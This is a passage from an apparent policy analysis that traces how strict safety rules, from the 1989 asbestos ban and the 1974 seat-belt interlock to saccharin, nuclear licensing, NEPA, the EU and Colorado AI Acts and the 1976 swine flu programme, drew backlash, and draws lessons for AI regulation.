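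By the 2010s the states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and manufacturers wanted a single federal standard. Democrats believed that weighing costs against benefits had caused the asbestos ban to fail, so when Congress reformed the law, their priority was to stop the EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. In return they accepted broader preemption of state laws. Rothschild thinks they fixed the wrong problem, since an agency that counts harms badly will also produce bad risk evaluations. She may underestimate what they gained, because Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement, which the judges had relied on heavily.

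In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American industry still used. Some manufacturers have up to twelve years to comply, according to Environmental Health News' *Trump administration abandons plan to weaken asbestos ban after public pushback*. In June 2025 the EPA, by then under President Trump, told the court that it would reconsider whether the ban went "beyond what is necessary" (The Independent, 2025). The agency dropped the plan within weeks.

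The asbestos ban is still in force. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit dismissed challenges from chemical companies that found the ban too strict and from a union and health groups that found it too weak. None of them had shown standing, the concrete injury that entitles someone to sue. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's account, says this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal and notes that asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated.

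The judges never considered whether the new ban was lawful. Two months earlier, other judges on the same court had struck down a 2024 EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, because of legal errors and insufficient evidence (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The agency therefore still faces the kind of review that ended the first ban, even under the reformed law.

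Thirty-three years passed between the court's decision and the second asbestos ban, even though belief in the danger of asbestos never fell. The delay probably caused fewer deaths than its length suggests, because asbestos use had peaked in 1973 and kept falling. The greater harm may have come from the thousands of other chemicals that the EPA had the power to regulate but didn't.

### The seat-belt interlock

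The interlocks that kept 1974 cars from starting were a response to drivers who had silenced earlier seat-belt reminders by knotting the belt or fastening it behind them. From 15 August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required a system that checked whether someone was sitting in the seat before the belt was pulled out or latched, according to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004). Carmakers could have offered automatic protection instead but chose interlocks, as *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001), from the LSU Center for Public Health Law, notes.

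The interlock rightly targeted unbelted drivers, who were the danger, but it burdened every driver on every trip. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also keep a car from starting, and a determined driver could defeat some systems by unplugging a connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. A columnist for The Detroit Bureau recalls that carmakers had only six months to prepare.

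Congress ended the interlock requirement on 27 October 1974, fourteen months after it began. The new law also barred NHTSA from requiring any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key (U.S. Code, 2009). Drivers had put up with earlier buzzers and Congress had not intervened, which suggests that a rule limited to reminders would have survived. After the interlock angered drivers, they lost patience with buzzers too.

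In 2004 the National Academies found that NHTSA was urging carmakers to install better seat belt reminders because the 1974 law still prevented it from requiring them. About 75% of Americans were wearing belts, compared with 90% to 95% of people in Canada, Australia and several northern European countries. Those countries also had different traffic laws and policing, so the missing reminders cannot explain the whole difference. In 2012 Congress allowed manufacturers to use seat belt interlocks to meet federal standards, but NHTSA still could not require them.

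Congress, at least, was no less convinced of the danger. The U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) took one power away from the regulator by banning the interlock, but gave it others. The statute also made manufacturers repair certain defective vehicles without charge and called for safety standards for school buses.

The alternatives took much longer. NHTSA ordered automatic belts or airbags in 1977, and Congress chose not to use the veto it had given itself in 1974. The Reagan administration withdrew the order in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled two years later that the administration had not given adequate reasons. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, required carmakers to phase in automatic protection unless states with two thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. New York passed the first such state law that year,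 and carmakers lobbied for others in the hope of avoiding airbags. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

Ten years passed between the end of the seat-belt interlock and the first state belt law, and more than twenty before every new car had airbags. A columnist for The Detroit Bureau estimates that losing the interlock led to 175,000 deaths, a rough guess that assumes drivers would have left the device connected. The interlock explains the limit on seat-belt buzzers but not the whole delay to airbags, which carmakers opposed because of their cost.

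### Saccharin and the Delaney clause

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not correct a fault in the saccharin ban. Under the Delaney clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, no additive counted as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals at any dose, so the FDA could not weigh the size of the risk or the usefulness of the product.

In 1977 Canadian researchers reported that large doses of saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats. The doses were equivalent to a person drinking 800 glasses of diet soda a day for life, according to Time's *Saccharin seems pretty safe*. The FDA announced a ban, as the law required. Saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the American market, so diabetics and dieters had nothing to replace it with.

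In April the FDA proposed a narrower rule that would have banned saccharin in prepared food and drink but allowed people to buy it as tablets or powder. According to American Heritage, this did not satisfy Congress either. The proposal would still have removed diet soda from the shops, and people had already heard that the government was taking away their sweetener. A narrower rule might have done better if the FDA had started with it, though the Delaney clause gave the agency little room to do that.

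In November 1977 Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*, which blocked the FDA's proposed saccharin ban for eighteen months, ordered more research and required warning labels. In 1980 Congress extended the moratorium to June 1981, then kept renewing it. The FDA formally gave up the proposal in 1991. In 2000 a federal programme removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress then ended the label requirement, according to Food Engineering.

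People stopped believing that saccharin was dangerous, and Time was calling it "pretty safe" about three years after the FDA proposed the ban. New evidence justified the change. Studies of people found little sign of the cancers, and researchers traced the tumours in rats to a process that does not seem to occur in humans. Some Americans may have doubted the risk sooner because they disliked the ban, as solution aversion would predict, but nobody can separate that effect from what they learned about the science. Nor can anyone count the years until effective regulation, because saccharin turned out not to need a ban.

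Congress took away the FDA's power over saccharin, a sweetener that people wanted, but left the agency's other powers in place. It did not turn against cancer regulation as a whole. During the dispute, Science for the People's *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* warned that legislators might gut the Delaney clause. Congress kept the clause in force for food additives, although in 1996 it stopped applying it to pesticide residues.

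An AI law could create the same trap. If it automatically banned any model that failed even one of a long list of safety tests, a regulator would have to ban a popular model over a trivial failure, and legislators would come under pressure to lift the ban. A regulator with some discretion could ask the developer to fix the problem instead.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is broad by design. It sets duties for general-purpose models, bans some practices and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use to make decisions about people. Providers of these high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. Many of these duties protect people from discrimination and error and have little to do with catastrophes.

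The Act's safety provisions for the most capable models came late. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models, and advocates of frontier safety pressed for them after ChatGPT appeared. Leicht judged that the Act was very unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI by the time it passed, and that advocates who had wanted only the general-purpose model rules shared the blame for the rest. He also thought that anger at the Act was damaging the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises those models.

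Companies complained about cost and uncertainty, and especially about having to comply before anyone had told them how. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the model developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose rules began to apply on 2 August 2025 as planned. But according to CMS, late technical standards and delays by national governments in setting up their authorities persuaded the EU that companies needed more time for the high-risk rules.

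The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Omnibus also eased some requirements for certain types of business.

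The same amendments made other parts of the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against mistaking the amendments for a general pause.

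The frontier safety provisions of the EU AI Act survived even though other parts of the Act were unpopular. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties but kept the duties on general-purpose models in place, although companies had asked them to delay both. Developers of the most capable models still have to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Unlike NHTSA in 1974, the AI Office gained powers after a backlash against the law it enforces.

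Timing helps explain the difference. The general-purpose rules had been in force for almost a year when the Omnibus passed, and the leading developers had already done much of the work to comply, so a delay would have saved them little. The high-risk rules were about to apply to thousands of companies that had not prepared. If both sets of rules had been due to take effect in August 2026, legislators might well have postponed both.

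The high-risk rules may have helped the frontier provisions pass. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT and wanted companies to regulate themselves. A separate law on those models could have failed then. The provisions were harder to remove from a large Act that most governments and the Parliament wanted to finish.

Damage to advocates' reputations is harder to rule out. Leicht wrote before the Omnibus existed, and the survival of the general-purpose rules does not refute him, since he was mostly concerned with whether advocates could win the next law. The Act's breadth also creates a practical risk, because an AI Office with more systems to police has fewer people for frontier models unless its budget grows. The original timetable gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026,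 so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will enforce these rules.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, had much the same scope as the EU's high-risk rules but did not address frontier models. It applied to AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had a duty of care to prevent discrimination. Those businesses also had to assess each system's impact and run a risk-management programme.

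Critics immediately attacked Colorado's AI law as too broad, burdensome for local businesses and unclear in its requirements (Byte Back, 2026). Technology companies warned that they might avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Governor Polis also had doubts, and the federal government objected (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

Colorado's legislature first postponed the start of its 2024 AI law from February to 30 June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court. According to Enterprise DNA, a training company, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April and the Justice Department joined the case. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement that had broad bipartisan support. The lawsuit probably sped up the replacement, but CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that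 legislators had been trying to revise the law since its adoption.

The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. It requires companies to document these tools and tell people about them, and gives certain rights to the people a decision affects. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to by contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

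At the start of December 2026, neither version of Colorado's AI Act was in force. The original never took effect, and its replacement is due to begin on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Coloradans will have waited more than two and a half years for any protection since their legislature passed the original in 2024. It also remains unknown whether the original would have been as burdensome as its critics said.

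Colorado's experience gives Salib some support, because a narrower law followed the overbroad one, with wide agreement. The first law may even have made the second possible, since companies facing strict duties on a fixed date had a reason to negotiate, as chemical manufacturers did when state laws multiplied. Without that deadline, the companies in Colorado might have preferred no law at all. But the compromise removed the duties that would have done most to make companies look for discrimination before it harmed anyone.

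The Colorado law had no frontier provisions to lose, and its troubles did not stop other states from adopting some. California and New York did so in late 2025, after critics had been attacking Colorado's law for more than a year. The risk to those frontier laws is federal preemption. Trump's executive order against state AI laws cited Colorado's rules on discrimination as a reason to act, and broad preemption would remove the frontier laws along with the kind of rules that people had complained about.

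## Strict rules that lasted: nuclear licensing and environmental review

Colorado's first AI law never took effect, but American reactor licensing and environmental review have each lasted more than fifty years. Critics say both grew much stricter than anyone planned and ended up blocking clean energy. People who oppose AI regulation often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulators smothered. If they are right, a strict rule can hurt the case for safety even if no court strikes it down and voters don't revolt. Its harms can build up over decades until people who share its purpose start to treat it as a warning.

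### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In late 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as licensing a reactor, before making them. But the AEC's rules let its hearing boards ignore environmental questions other than radiation unless someone raised them, and excluded from review any harms that another public body already regulated.

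A citizens' group challenged these rules over a plant on Chesapeake Bay, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected them in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The court wrote that the AEC could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for objections. The agency had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs and consider alternatives. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) pointed out that the same reasoning applied to every other federal agency.

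The AEC now had to examine a broad range of "conventional" environmental effects at every plant that needed a construction permit or an operating licence (*Resources* magazine, 1971). It stopped licensing plants for eighteen months while it rewrote its rules (Wikipedia, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*). The first reactor at Calvert Cliffs received its operating licence in 1974.

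The delay was expensive, but the AEC had caused much of it by doing as little as possible under the new Act. Many people also thought the AEC could not honestly regulate an industry it was promoting. Just Security cites this conflict of interest as the reason Congress gave reactor licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975.

### Why reactors became so expensive

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paused new licences and ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. Builders had to document their work in more detail, and NRC inspectors stationed at the sites watched the work. New requirements cost the most at half-built plants, where workers had to tear out what they had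 just installed. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and the cost of those plants rose sharply.

Costs had been rising well before the accident, though. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries and compares their "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. For the 48 American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, this cost rose from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,800–2,500. Three Mile Island cannot explain that increase, but earlier rules might, including the reviews that followed Calvert Cliffs.

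Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. In *Not Dead Yet*, the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank behind the study, describes costs in France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India as fairly stable. If so, something about the United States made its reactors expensive, and regulation is an obvious possible cause.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected this reading of the data. They said that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also objected to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. Suppose a reactor costs $4 billion before interest, and the utility spends the money evenly while borrowing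 at 8% a year. The total is about $4.9 billion if construction takes five years and $6.6 billion if it takes twelve. Overnight costs also leave out the interest added by any delay that regulators cause, so this objection doesn't help the regulators' case.

Koomey and his co-authors agree that stricter rules after Three Mile Island raised costs. But 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident, when utilities already faced new competitors and unpredictable demand for electricity. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) found that costs in seven countries stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. One American court or agency could hardly have caused such a widespread change by itself.

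*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes of the overruns. Across 107 American plants, the cost of a plant rose by about 115% with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. Repeating a design generally didn't lower costs, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs examined.

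They then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items and calculated how much each item added to the increase between 1976 and 1987:

item's share = rise in the item's cost / rise in the plant's total cost

Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase, although the reactor design stayed the same. A 1988 federal cost database lists as causes many new safety rules and standards, designers' reactions to them, constant rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that resulted. Many of these causes start with regulation but depend on how companies handled it, so the 72% does not measure what the rules cost.

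Eash-Gates and colleagues did estimate how much safety regulation contributed to the rising cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in during an accident. They attributed about 30% of the increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction, and about another 30% to research and redesign. Most of the rest came from workers getting less done for reasons other than regulatory requirements, such as poor management.

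The 30% figure covers only the containment building, whose direct cost was just 3% to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, so it can't be applied to whole plants. It also depends on the researchers' judgment about which activities had slowed the workers down. The figure may be too low, because some of the redesign was also for safety.

Bad management added costs of its own. Skilled workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for materials, tools or another crew. In a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the lost time. At two recent projects, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed. Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the cost increase, but nobody has shown that it caused most of it.

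### No safe dose

The NRC bases its radiation limits on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk falls in proportion to the dose and reaches zero only when the dose is zero. High doses cause cancer, but the assumption is difficult to test at low doses because any extra cancers are hard to find among the many that people get anyway.

The NRC estimates that 100 millirem a year, the legal limit for a member of the public, raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* The average American gets about 620 millirem a year from all sources, natural and artificial. Under the linear model:

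extra risk = 0.35 percentage points × (extra millirem per year / 100)

The NRC's objective for waste water from a nuclear plant is to keep exposure to 3 millirem a year or less, which adds about 0.01 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer, a negligible amount for one person. If a million people received that dose, the model would predict about 105 extra deaths on top of some 200,000 from cancer, far too few to detect. But a regulator who accepts the model has to treat those deaths as real, and can always save a few more lives by asking for a slightly lower dose.

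A second rule, known as ALARA, requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", as well as below the legal limits. "Reasonably" was meant to let them weigh the cost when deciding how far to reduce exposure. In practice "people just drove doses as low as possible", Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas. This caution can cause harm. Another specialist explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) that a worker sent into an area with slightly radioactive air may wear a respirator and full protective clothing, and then suffer heat stress that is more dangerous than the radiation.

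Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, replies that ALARA has always allowed such trade-offs, and that people attack it because they misunderstand it. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) proposes that the NRC keep the principle, publish guidance for operators on when a dose is low enough, and instruct inspectors to accept such doses.

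### The loosening since 2024

The political reaction against the NRC was bipartisan, but it took decades to produce legislation. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed Congress with large majorities, directed the NRC to work efficiently and to avoid limiting civilian nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump went much further and ordered a broad revision of the NRC's rules. His executive order directed the agency to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, both of which it described as "flawed", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*.

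Petitioners had raised doubts about the danger of low doses earlier, when they asked the NRC to drop the linear model. Some of them argued that a little radiation is good for people. According to an NRC voting record, a commissioner voted in 2021 to reject the petitions because there was no convincing evidence that low doses are harmless. The White House may have been readier to doubt the danger because it disliked the rules, as solution aversion would predict, or it may simply have adopted one side of an old scientific dispute.

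In July 2026 the NRC proposed abolishing ALARA but kept the linear model, which it called the most appropriate basis for radiation protection, according to the American Institute of Physics. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the NRC also declined to name a dose below which radiation is perfectly safe, because the evidence did not support one. Under the proposal, a plant that exposes the public to less than 25 millirem a year would not have to reduce the dose further. Between 25 and 100 millirem, the plant could weigh the costs and benefits of reducing it, and doses above 100 millirem would still be illegal.

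After half a century of strict rules, and under a president who disliked them, the NRC changed how it regulates radiation exposure but still considered the exposure dangerous. Its own estimate also suggests that ALARA was never the reason reactors were unaffordable. The NRC expects the change to save the whole industry $9.53 million a year, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion.

Loosening one rule can expose a weakness in another. American radiation workers may legally receive 5,000 millirem a year, while the international recommendation is an average of 2,000. The NRC once decided that matching the lower figure was not worth the expense because workers were already receiving less than that. ALARA was one reason their doses were so low, so removing it makes the 5,000-millirem limit matter more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections,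 Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* warns that exposure will rise. The NRC and the industry reply that companies will keep doses down because high-radiation work is slow and expensive.

The changes the NRC has finalised so far are narrower. In October 2026 it let companies use test results from government demonstration reactors in commercial licence applications, the first major reactor rule completed under the order (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). It then set a timetable for disputed licences, with most hearings to finish in about a year, whereas previously they often took years (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November it restricted its independent safety committee to new or important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role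 to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The agency's chairman expects the overhaul to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

Some of these changes look like sensible repairs, but others could go too far. Just Security warns that moving licensing work to the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, could recreate the conflict of interest that discredited the AEC.

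### What the public thought of reactors

Polls show no steady trend towards seeing reactors as safe and the rules as pointless. Such a trend would be expected if decades of strict regulation had made people doubt the danger. In the mid-1970s most Americans favoured building more nuclear plants. Support fell after Three Mile Island, and by the late 1980s, after the Chernobyl disaster, most were opposed.

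Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour nuclear energy. The share who did was 62% in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made new energy sources seem less necessary in 2016. The NRC's rules did not change enough to explain the 18-point fall or the 17-point recovery. In 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, 57% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear plants were safe and 40% that they were not.

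That 57% could include both people who think reactors were never very dangerous and people who trust them because the rules are strict. The two groups would react differently to looser rules, but the question doesn't separate them. It also doesn't measure whether respondents think the NRC is too strict. Still, the polls make it unlikely that strict licensing turned most Americans against nuclear safety, since accidents and energy prices match the changes in opinion much better.

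Legislators and energy specialists were more affected. They saw American projects running years late while other countries finished theirs, and some who wanted nuclear power for climate reasons came to see the NRC as an obstacle. AI safety advocates might face the same result, with the public still wanting protection but Congress no longer trusting the agency meant to provide it.

### How a short law grew

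NEPA mainly requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. It does not forbid harmful projects. It does not mention lawsuits by citizens, but another statute lets people ask a court to overturn an agency's arbitrary decisions, and after Calvert Cliffs they knew that judges would enforce NEPA's procedure strictly.

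An opponent who could not stop a project by showing that it was harmful could now try to show that the agency had failed to study something. Suppose a statement covers 20 subjects, and a court has a 2% chance of finding fault with each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one fault is:

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

If the agency writes much more about every subject and cuts each chance to 0.5%, the total falls to about 10%. The public may learn nothing useful from the extra pages, but an official who has lost a case will want them. By the 2010s a full statement averaged more than 600 pages and took about four and a half years, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. Only about 1% of federal actions need one, though these include many of the largest projects.

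NEPA created self-reinforcing feedback by giving opponents of a road, a mine or a wind farm a legal tool that they had reason to defend, whether or not they cared about the environment in general. Builders paid for the delays, but each project affected a different group of them, so they organised slowly, unlike the car owners in Milan, who all faced the same ban on the same day.

In 2023 Congress capped most full environmental impact statements at 150 pages and two years, in a law signed by President Biden, a Democrat who strongly supported climate policy. The Supreme Court set further limits in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah after a review of some 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit, the court that had decided Calvert Cliffs, had ruled that the review needed more analysis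 of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a "legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak". The majority held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects before or after the one they are approving, and that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study. Three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The justices could rule this way without doubting that drilling causes pollution.

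Salib counts on legislatures to fix imperfect laws, but Congress took 53 years to fix this one. In the meantime, a project delayed by a lawsuit might never have been built, and its sponsor could not recover the lost time.

### Does the comparison work for AI?

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) uses both histories to argue that safety advocates should not ask governments to control AI. He says politicians care about the next election and their own country, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other countries and later generations. He concludes that governments will regulate AI to protect organised groups at home and keep developing it for their armed forces. He argues that they did the same with nuclear technology, restricting civilian reactors while racing to build weapons.

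Tabarrok regards the success of the 1970s environmental movement as about the most that AI safety advocates can hope for. The movement won some of the most powerful laws ever passed, including the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), but governments and interest groups then used them for other purposes. According to Tabarrok, NEPA has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms, so a law meant to protect the environment now slows the replacement of fossil fuels. He expects the same to happen to AI rules, because many proposals would require permits for models much as NEPA governs permits for construction.

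The nuclear half of this argument is weak. The United States built atomic bombs before it had a civilian nuclear industry to regulate, so strict licensing did not cause the arms race. David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok, argues that a government can spend heavily on military AI no matter how much it restricts private AI companies. He adds that slowing commercial research would probably slow military uses too, since companies do much of the basic science.

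Tabarrok's case is stronger on NEPA, a law about information that opponents have used to delay projects that would reduce pollution. But he exaggerates how one-sided the law is. Congress exempted some oil and gas drilling in 2005, but environmental groups also used NEPA to delay the oil railway in *Seven County*.

The commenter tlevin objects that Tabarrok has chosen his examples selectively. Tlevin grants that some regulations backfire, but argues that predicting the same for AI rules requires showing that failures like NEPA are more common or more relevant than successes. Tlevin counts the Clean Air Act, the bans on CFCs and the removal of lead from petrol as successes.

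The EPA estimated in 2011 that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would bring benefits of about $2 trillion in 2020 at a cost of about $65 billion. The agency was judging its own programme, but even if it greatly overestimated the benefits, they would still exceed the costs. The amount of lead in young American children's blood has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, and the removal of lead from petrol was a major reason. One clumsy provision of the Clean Air Act set looser standards for existing plants than for new ones, which encouraged companies to keep old coal plants running, but it did not discredit clean air as a goal.

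Whether AI is more like lead or reactors depends on what one compares. Officials can measure lead in petrol and in blood, and refiners had other ways to make fuel. A catastrophe caused by AI would be more like a reactor accident, so rare that regulators would have trouble knowing when they had done enough. Tabarrok's comparison with reactors is closer in this respect.

The two histories suggest that an AI law requiring developers to make risk "as low as reasonably achievable", without defining what is low enough, would probably lead to the same gradual tightening as ALARA. If the law also let anyone sue over a danger that a company had failed to study, developers would write reports for judges instead of looking for faults. The frontier AI laws of California and New York contain no such general right to sue, and neither makes developers wait for a permit. Tabarrok's warning applies less to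 these laws than to requiring a licence for every training run, as some advocates have wanted.

Another commenter, Mjreard, accepts that energy regulation as a whole has done badly but thinks this is the wrong thing to measure, because advocates can't choose between a country's overall policy and no policy. In the early 2000s, supporters of solar power in Germany won public investment that had enormous benefits for the climate, without having to support the country's restrictions on nuclear power. If they had stayed out of the debate, Germany would probably have had the same bad policies without the solar investment. By the same reasoning, AI safety advocates should press for narrow rules against catastrophe, because other groups will lobby for their own rules anyway.

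Tabarrok calls this fair but thinks even narrow advocacy is risky, because it spreads a fear that others can use. His example is a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. The exchange shows how easily a politician can attach a warning to a different cause, but not that the warning made policy worse, since Blumenthal could have worried about jobs without it.

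## When a danger becomes one party's cause: swine flu, climate and COVID

The NRC kept its view of low-dose radiation under a president who disliked its rules, partly because it employs specialists who can judge the evidence. Most voters cannot judge a reactor or an AI model for themselves, so they rely on people they trust, including politicians. A party cue is a signal from party leaders to their supporters about what to think on an issue. According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), people fall back on such shortcuts, which are often unreliable, when a subject is hard to follow.

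Party cues can turn a question of fact into a question of loyalty. While both parties ignore a danger, nobody can guess a voter's party from his opinion about it. If one party's leaders then campaign on the danger and the other's dismiss it, a voter who disagrees with his own party may annoy his friends and family. Being mistaken does him almost no harm, since one person's opinion cannot change the climate or the safety of an AI model, so he has more reason to agree with his friends than to be right.

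Solution aversion differs from following a party cue because it depends on the remedy. A Republican who doubts climate change because he dislikes a carbon tax should become less doubtful when someone from either party proposes a market remedy. If he is following a party cue, he should doubt climate change whenever Democrats raise the alarm, even if they propose nothing and a tax would cost him nothing. Advocates can reduce solution aversion by redesigning the rule, but a redesign does little to persuade people who are reacting to its sponsor.

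A warning from the other party can make people less likely to believe in a danger. If a Republican thinks Democratic politicians would warn of a disaster whether or not it was real, their warning should leave his belief unchanged. His belief could fall if he thinks Democrats raise more alarms when there is no danger, if he takes his own leaders' silence as a sign that they looked into it and found nothing, or if he simply doesn't want to agree with Democrats.

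### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 an unfamiliar influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The physician Harvey Fineberg recalled in an interview with WNYC Studios that one soldier left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 recruits, but nobody found a case in the surrounding towns.

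On 10 March a federal advisory committee recommended vaccinating the whole population, though one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), pressed the government to decide within two weeks. Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed to fertilise more. In his memo, Sencer argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

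President Gerald Ford was then running in the Republican presidential primaries. He consulted eminent scientists and announced the programme at a press conference with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. Congress provided $137 million. Then the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government accepted liability for injuries, which made people suspect that something was wrong with it. Vaccination began in October, and three elderly people soon died after getting their shots at the same clinic. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine was responsible, but the deaths dominated the news.

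The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among the people who had received the vaccine. Early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely. A later estimate put the figure at 7.6 times, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*:

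45 million vaccinations × 10 extra cases per million = 450 extra cases

The risk of dying was about 1 in 2 million. That would have been a small risk to accept for protection during an epidemic, but no epidemic had come. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December 1976 and never resumed vaccination against swine flu.

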